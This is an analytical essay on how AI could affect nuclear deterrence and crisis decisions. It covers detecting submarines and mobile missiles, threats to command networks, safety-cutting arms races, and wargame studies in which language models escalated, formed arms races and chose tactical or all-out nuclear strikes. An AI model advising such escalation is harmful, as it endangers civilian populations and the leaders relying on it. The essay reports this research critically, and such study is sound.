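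More speculative proposals would put real assets at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back. The United States could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These would have to make up a large part of its arsenal and correctly detect whether an attack had happened, even if either side tried to fool them. Limiting where a weapon can work would be simpler, because the weapon would only need to detect its own location. Another proposal is a mechanism that automatically shuts down valuable American systems, such as the power supply to military data centres, if it detects an American first strike. But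 a false alarm could cripple the country even if it had kept its promise.

AI that could not help with trampling, or that always refused to, would provide the most complete reassurance. Patell and Guest give several reasons why this is out of reach for now. Users can often get models to do things their developers tried to forbid. Rivals would have to be sure that no secret data centre held an unrestricted model. A restricted model might still help to build an unrestricted successor, or make scientific discoveries that lead to new weapons without further help from AI.

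Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. The measures it could adopt soon are most useful while rivals are still unsure where AI is heading. Even then, American leaders might not learn whether a rival believed them until it was too late to offer more.

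## Whether AI could destroy the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons

A country that has fallen behind in AI is still very dangerous to attack if it can destroy its attacker's cities in return. Fearon makes this point in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army to do terrible harm to its people, so safety depended on a large army and an economy that could support it. Nuclear missiles can reach cities whichever army is winning. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon therefore thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another.

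Nuclear powers can still fight over lesser things. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. But it can bid only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, so if a technology took away this second-strike capability, the stronger side would again tend to win.

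Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons before anyone launches them, disable the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. They think AI could help with all three but would probably not make any of them reliable.

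### How sure an attacker would have to be

Suppose an attack has probability π of destroying every weapon the victim could fire back. If it works, the attacker gains a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The attack itself costs I. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the smallest prize that would justify attacking by setting the expected gain, πV − (1 − π)D − I, to zero:

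V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 102. At 90 per cent it needs about 12, and at 99 per cent only about 2.

This formula treats retaliation as all or nothing. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that is roughly right, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American policy has long followed the idea of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If a failed attack still reduced the damage from 100 to 10, an attacker with only an even chance of complete success would need a prize of 12, the same as an attacker who was 90 per cent sure in the original example. If leaders think in terms of damage limitation, AI could therefore weaken deterrence even if it could not find every submarine.

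### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. An attacker would have to locate every one at sea at the same time, precisely enough to aim at it, and sink them all before any could fire. Winter-Levy says each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The search area for submarines is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, and commercial shipping is making the sea noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that some have collided underwater.

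Submarines have not always been this safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy listened with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones placed to exploit a layer of the ocean in which sound carries unusually far. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet submarines at once.

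*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how one country might find another's secret data centre on the seabed. Although a large data centre would stay in one place and hum constantly, finding it by sound would probably require secretly placed sensors unless the host country cooperated. A submarine would probably be harder to hear, because it moves and is built to be quiet.

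AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and it may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can pick up. A model might detect a submarine from several such traces when no single one is convincing, and fleets of underwater drones could follow up. AI might also improve the sensors. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors are extremely sensitive to magnetic disturbances but need intense cooling, which is awkward at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

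A more exotic method would detect the antineutrinos that a submarine's reactor gives off. These particles pass through steel and seawater almost unimpeded, so no hull can block them. During the Cold War, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, studied this idea and reached a rather negative conclusion. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea because detectors have improved and more countries are sending missile submarines to sea.

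Antineutrinos from a submarine's reactor are hard to detect because they tend to pass through detectors as well as hulls. KamLAND, a Japanese detector containing about 1,000 tonnes of liquid, at first recorded roughly one reactor antineutrino every two days. These came from power stations about 180 kilometres away on average, with a combined output hundreds of times that of a submarine reactor. Scaling down suggests that KamLAND would record about one antineutrino a week from a submarine 18 kilometres away, and the submarine would have moved far away by then.

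A country hiding its submarines can respond to better sensors by jamming or sabotaging them, or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines mostly near home, where their own sensors can warn of hunters. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

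### Why eight submarines may be no safer than one

Suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and an attacker locates each one independently with probability q. The attacker finds all eight with probability q^8, so at least one escapes with probability 1 − q^8. That probability is 99.6 per cent if q is 0.5 and still 57 per cent if q is 0.9. It falls to 8 per cent only when q reaches 0.99.

The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it has a 99 per cent chance of finding each submarine but sinks only 90 per cent of those it finds, the chance that at least one survives is 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if it sinks every one it finds.

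These figures are reassuring only if the chance of finding each submarine is independent of whether the others are found. A breakthrough in sensing would expose all eight at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker has a sensor that finds every submarine, and that without it the attacker finds none. Each submarine still has a 50 per cent chance of escaping, but the chance that at least one escapes falls from 99.6 per cent to 50 per cent, and building more submarines of the same kind would not raise it.

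Adding a different kind of weapon would help the defender, because a sensor that finds submarines won't find missiles on trucks in a forest. If the attacker has an even chance of finding every submarine and an independent even chance of finding every mobile missile, it finds everything only a quarter of the time. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear weapon, as the United States does with submarines, bombers and missiles in silos. Britain has only submarines, and usually only one of its four is on patrol, so its chance of keeping a weapon at sea is 1 − q.

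Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how quickly undersea sensing could improve. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research in the field ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Shipyards began the first in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and the class should serve until late in the century. In the thought experiment, before the last of the twelve had gone on patrol, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected for the end of the class's life.

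The factor of ten is an assumption, and the example speeds up only the hunter's research. Faster science could also produce quieter machinery and better decoys. The hunter would still have to build its sensors and spread them across the oceans, partly in waters where the other side could destroy them. But a navy can't easily rebuild submarines that are already at sea, so a sudden advance in sensing could leave them exposed for years even if a remedy had been designed.

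### Tracking missiles on the road

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. An attacker has to know where all the trucks are shortly before it fires, and allow for how far they could drive while its warheads are in the air.

Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres. If the warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, and covering that would take about 44 warheads. If the warhead comes from a submarine only ten minutes away, the circle shrinks to 140 square kilometres and five warheads are enough. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker, but even five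 warheads per launcher would soon use up an arsenal.

Finding mobile launchers suits AI better than hunting submarines does. Satellites and intercepted signals already provide more data than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides plenty of pictures for training a model. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard. Lalwani points out that many countermeasures are cheap and don't need advanced AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive faster. In a war, it could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage.

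But an attacker who strikes in peacetime may have few weapons to search for. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large AI lead could make counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, practical. The longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale), adds that most weapons ordinarily sit at known silos, airfields, ports and garrisons, with only a handful of submarines hidden at sea. A surprise attack would then depend almost entirely on finding those submarines. A country can protect itself by keeping more of its weapons on the move, but this is expensive. An attacker may also have to disarm the victim's nuclear allies.

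### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence has to detect a launch, tell real warheads from decoys and hit objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

An imperfect missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first. Suppose a defence stops 90 per cent of warheads and the enemy has 1,000. If the enemy fires them all, about 100 get through. If a surprise attack has already destroyed 990, the enemy can fire only ten. On average one gets through, and there is a 35 per cent chance that none does. So a missile defence can alarm a rival even if its owner wants it only for protection. As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains, the United States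 and the Soviet Union came to see such defences as a threat to the balance between them, and agreed to limit them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

AI could predict missile paths, tell warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. But a model needs data on what enemy decoys look like, and the enemy can spoil that data by staging misleading missile tests. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. The automated factories Aschenbrenner describes might overcome that disadvantage by building interceptors in vast numbers, although rivals would see the construction and have time to respond.

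They might respond by avoiding the shield. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean to reach a port, and Fearon thinks American missile defence was one of the reasons. He suggests that a desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. This might preserve deterrence, but nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities would make the world much more dangerous in other ways, including through accidents or theft.

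### Silencing the order to fire

An attacker might try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites that watch for launches, radars, command aircraft and radio links. AI could help an attacker follow mobile command posts, but it can do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which might survive a nuclear explosion directly above it.

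Cyberattack is the most uncertain threat. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, and because nuclear command networks are secret, outsiders don't know how many flaws remain in them. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the victim's weapons. But the malicious software would have to stay hidden inside the network until needed, and a victim who discovered it might think an attack was about to begin. The attacker also couldn't test it on the real network, only on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws.

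Fearon recommends much stricter air gaps, and codes on paper for messages that must travel by radio, although Stuxnet did get past an air gap. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, though a country facing such an AI would have problems well beyond its nuclear weapons.

Destroying the network may still not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open if he or she concluded that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that could trigger retaliation if the country's leaders were dead.

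### Whether a leader could trust the plan

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, think nuclear forces are more exposed than most of their colleagues believe. In 2006 they argued that the United States would probably soon be able to wipe out Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces by striking first. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that seventeen years later they renewed their warning about the end of mutual assured destruction. On their view, nuclear forces were already becoming easier to destroy without AI, and AI would speed this up. Thick concrete protects a missile against a near miss but not a direct hit, and more accurate weapons make direct hits common. Better sensors similarly make hiding less effective.

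Fearon replies that a successful attack would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. If a plan has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but nobody could measure by how much. An AI system could estimate the chance of success, but a leader would have no past attacks to check the estimate against. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* also describes his suggestion that AI will improve deception so much that AI becomes a "fog of war machine".

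The strongest point in Fearon's favour is that leaders have a great deal to lose by being wrong. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons. But his argument works best if the defender has time to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI improves faster than armed forces can respond. A defender would notice if its enemy put millions of new sensors in the ocean, but might not notice if a new model suddenly let the enemy interpret data it already had much better. The defender could then keep relying on hiding places that no longer worked.

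Winter-Levy still expects institutions to slow the attacker too, since generals would need to rewrite plans and persuade a leader to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on a computer's advice. That seems right for most governments, but I am less confident of it in a crisis, when a leader may be weighing an attack that might fail against the fear that the other side will strike first.

### What fear can do by itself

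A state may act as if its nuclear forces were vulnerable even if they aren't. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* describes workshops that RAND held for a 2018 study of nuclear weapons in 2040. Many of the AI experts doubted that the technology would be good enough by then to matter much. The nuclear strategists replied that it wouldn't have to work perfectly, as long as an adversary thought it did. The experts' doubts predate today's AI models, but the strategists' argument still holds.

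Fear can lead a state to build more weapons. If a rival can destroy 90 per cent of its arsenal, a state needs 1,000 warheads for 100 to survive. If AI raises that share to 99 per cent, or the state believes it has, the state needs 10,000. The rival then sees an arsenal ten times larger and can't be sure it is only for retaliation. China had a couple of hundred warheads when Lieber and Press published their warning in 2006 and has about 600 now. Many analysts think concern about American counterforce and missile defence is one reason for the increase, although China may also want a larger arsenal for prestige or to gain more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

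Fear can also lead a state to put its forces on alert. If an attack would destroy 99 per cent of its mobile missiles in their garrisons but only half of them once they had dispersed, the state has a reason to disperse them in a crisis. The other side may see this as preparation for war, and if it was considering an attack, it has to act before the missiles leave. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in 1983 in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union feared a first strike even though it had tens of thousands of warheads and could not realistically have been disarmed.

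Some measures that protect weapons also make accidents more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often. Submarines that keep radio silence are harder to find but also harder to call back. If a government lets junior officers launch weapons in case its leaders die, an enemy gains less by killing the leaders, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake.

Lalwani recommends starting with measures that would be useful however fast AI develops, such as checking nuclear networks for weaknesses and bringing AI specialists into nuclear planning. She also wants governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, because a rival may believe them and begin dispersing its missiles.

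## AI advice and automation in a crisis

When a rival begins dispersing its missiles, a government has to work out what the move means and how to respond, sometimes within minutes. Sensors detect the movement, analysts interpret it, advisers draw up options, a leader gives an order and the armed forces carry it out. AI could speed up each step, but it could also introduce a mistake at the start that nobody has time to notice.

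### Deciding whether an alarm is real

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that Oko did not use machine learning. But a modern AI system could make the same kind of mistake, and an officer who trusted it more than Petrov trusted Oko might pass the warning on.

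Petrov's doubt made sense because surprise attacks are rare. Take a warning system that almost never misses an attack and has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. The officer then has good reason to believe it, although the system is no more reliable.

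A second sensor with the same error rate makes alarms much more reliable if the two fail independently. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so even in quiet times a joint alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, a single flaw in the model could set off both alarms, and the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

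AI might recognise a missile launch faster than people can, and it doesn't get tired. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time needed to identify it from six minutes to two, the leader has 23 minutes left instead of 19. The defence writer Peter Singer, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), writes that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons can cut this to less than ten minutes because their AI-enabled guidance steers them around sensors, which delays detection.

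Developers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks, since there are no recordings of real ones, and it might fail on something the simulation left out. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals. If the model worked well for years, a government might cut the number of watch officers, and there might be nobody in Petrov's position when it failed.

### Judging what the other side is doing

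Analysts then have to work out what the rival intends. AI can help them sort the evidence, but they may stop checking its work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants did a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other entirely valid evidence.

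Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, contributed to deaths in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews relied too heavily on a system that was supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People can also trust a machine too little. Early in the American Civil War, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. An officer who distrusted a good warning system might similarly ignore its evidence that an alarm was false. According to the article, armed forces will probably trust AI too much, then too little, before they learn from experience what it can do, which would make the early years of military AI the most dangerous.

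An opponent can exploit misplaced trust. According to Singer, recent Chinese wargames have included ways to "break intelligence" by distorting what the other side's AI perceives. He adds that faked images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. AI can help detect such fakes, but a government that has been fooled may start to doubt genuine evidence, including evidence that its rival is standing down.

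### Asking a language model what to do

Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them. A language model could list alternatives and objections within a minute, which might help a leader who doesn't have days to decide. Researchers have had models play wargames to try to find out whether their advice would be any good.

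*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US military reportedly began evaluating five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023. In the researchers' own experiment, copies of a model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models and three starting conditions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, and some justified their choices by citing the advantages of striking first. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

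It also had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams drawn from 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. People and models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on details of the set-up, such as whether they wrote out a discussion between team members or only stated the team's decision. The models also could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. A government could therefore get different advice by wording the same question differently, perhaps without knowing it.

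Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both experiments, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, her team suspects that the models are aggressive because the text they learn from contains much more about conflict than about crises that ended quietly.

### What the 95 per cent counts

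The best-known experiment of this kind comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a regime fighting for survival.

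Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

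Newspapers reported that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, and even Singer, who is sceptical of such research, summarises the result that way. The figure is actually the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon at least once, which means 20 of the 21. It is not the share of decisions. It is not the share of games that ended in all-out nuclear war either. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. (Confusingly, Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures.)

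All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Payne's tally includes these two cases, so some of the tactical nuclear attacks counted in the 95 per cent figure may also have been accidents.

Other results are more worrying than the headline result. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing badly. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every such game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. A government that had tested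 GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't say for certain that time pressure caused the change.

### How far a game predicts a real crisis

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. No victory condition depended on how many people died. A model that was trying to win might therefore use nuclear weapons in the game without being inclined to recommend them to a real president. But a real adviser could also receive badly chosen goals, and would need to notice what they left out.

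Different games give different results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version the players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson given the earlier studies. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings and that newer models may behave differently. A more recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Together the experiments are good evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the situation and the wording, but we can't use them to estimate how often real crises would end in war if leaders took advice from AI.

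Human players can be reckless too. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider describes wargames in which she put people on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. Some had a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command network. Players were told that nobody knew how much it would disable or for how long, but they routinely overestimated the weapon, which made first strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces more likely. The effect was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy. Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worries that inexperienced leaders could place the same faith in an AI system that promises an easy victory. She also thinks AI could benefit better-trained users and commanders, including by improving early warning and reducing the influence of fear, anger and fatigue.

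### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

Singer thinks research on AI and nuclear launch addresses the wrong problem, because no government is likely to let a machine decide. An enemy could manipulate the machine's data, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides for it to learn from. Above all, he thinks politicians trust their own judgement far too much to give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

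Armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and AI helped them find and track targets that were often moving. But nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. In a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military, none involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

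This is a convincing case against the idea that a government will soon put a language model in charge of its missiles, and Payne writes that nobody proposes doing so. It is less convincing about advice. Singer says leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but Skitka's participants also made their own decisions, and the aid still caused them to make errors. A president who never opens an AI program may still depend on a briefing by officers who used one.

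Governments could also have a reason to give up some control deliberately. Payne cites survey experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because a frightened leader can't call it off. This would appeal most to a country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack, since one that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from such risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation, and notes Russian interest in uncrewed bombers and submarines with nuclear weapons.

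### When automated systems respond to each other

In conventional fighting, AI systems are more likely to act on their own, because people may be too slow to stop an incoming swarm of drones. Suppose country A's system responds to each attack with *a* times the force of that attack, and country B's responds with *b* times. Each full round of replies multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The fighting dies down if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

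If a and b are both 1.1, the force is about 117 times larger after 50 replies. At one reply every two seconds, that takes less than two minutes. If people took an hour over each decision, the same 50 replies would take more than two days, and someone would probably have called the other government by then. The rules are equally bad at both speeds, but only the slower one leaves time to change them. One cautious side can be enough to stop the escalation. If a is 1.3 but b is 0.7, the product is 0.91 and the fighting fades, although B has to accept being hit harder than it hits back.

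Neither country would know the other's number beforehand. As Singer notes, no state will reveal its real military AI in peacetime, so two such systems may first interact during a live crisis. Testing each system alone would not show how they behave together.

Fast conventional fighting could also affect nuclear decisions. A government that might lose within hours may prepare to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. However, nuclear powers have long planned for losing a conventional war, and their leaders want to keep control of escalation. The danger of this speed may depend partly on whether the two sides keep their nuclear and conventional command networks separate, since a quick attack on a shared network could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

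### Forecasts that both sides could share

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers a different use of AI. She hopes AGI could improve prediction by serving as "cognitive infrastructure", a tool for working out what might happen before anyone acts. It might trace how a blockade would affect politics inside the blockaded country, or estimate how likely a fight between allies of two great powers is to draw in both powers. Its main use would be to warn leaders about consequences they had missed.

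Kreps thinks most crises escalate because the two sides misread each other. Rival governments could keep their own systems secret but agree on common methods for testing scenarios and presenting the results. If American and Chinese forecasts then both predicted that a certain naval exercise would look like preparation for an invasion, both governments would know to avoid it or explain it first. Kreps argues that the sameness people often complain about in AI writing could be an advantage in a crisis, because both sides would be working from similar expectations.

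Her plan still depends on openness, which a race discourages, and she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She accepts that governments might treat a flawed forecast as neutral truth, and that small errors could build up over several steps of a decision. She proposes testing the systems early and agreeing on how to respond when they fail, much as air forces keep maintenance records for aircraft.

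Payne's games provide a little evidence about shared expectations, because each model played once against itself. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude against Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. One game per pair proves very little, but the results suggest that having the same AI on both sides does not guarantee peace, and the AI's goals may matter more.

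The games also show how forecasts can fail. Claude usually predicted its opponents well in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted a milder move. Forecasts based on past behaviour may be least reliable when a desperate government does something it has never done before, which is when Kreps would most want leaders to use them.

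### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House account, both countries should also develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's summary of the meeting repeated the point about human control, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still raise the alarm, interpret the enemy's intentions and recommend a launch, provided a person gave the order.

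Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He used "SI", for superintelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agreement would apply to conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much of conventional war it would cover. A drone that chooses its own target would break the agreement if humans must take part in every decision, but it may be allowed if only major actions count.

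The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words describe a shared aim, without mentioning military decisions or an agreement already made. Trump also said that both leaders want regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments still have to settle what counts as a major action and how much a human has to do, perhaps in their new dialogue on AI.

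Even with clear definitions, each side would struggle to check the other's compliance. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program fired it. A country could also switch from human approval to automatic firing by changing its software on the first day of a war. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds still counts as a human taking part. Opening the command system to inspectors would help but would expose military secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

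Both promises can be useful even though nobody can check them. If Singer is right, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and a promise that both sides want to keep needs little checking. The harder cases are promises that a government might want to break if it were losing a war, and countries that have promised nothing. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are not parties to either understanding.

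American policy goes further than the 2024 statement in one respect. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and analysis that shape a leader's view of the crisis.

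## Racing to develop AI at the expense of safety

Keeping people in charge of weapons helps only if the AI they rely on does what they intend. Making sure of that takes time, and a company or government that fears being overtaken may feel it can't spare any. Each developer might then take risks it would avoid if it had no rivals.

### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

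A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses:

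s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is already worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity, both abandon safety entirely.

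The leader wins in all these cases, and it takes risks only to keep the follower from catching up. So a country can be clearly ahead and still be in danger from the race.

### More teams and more information

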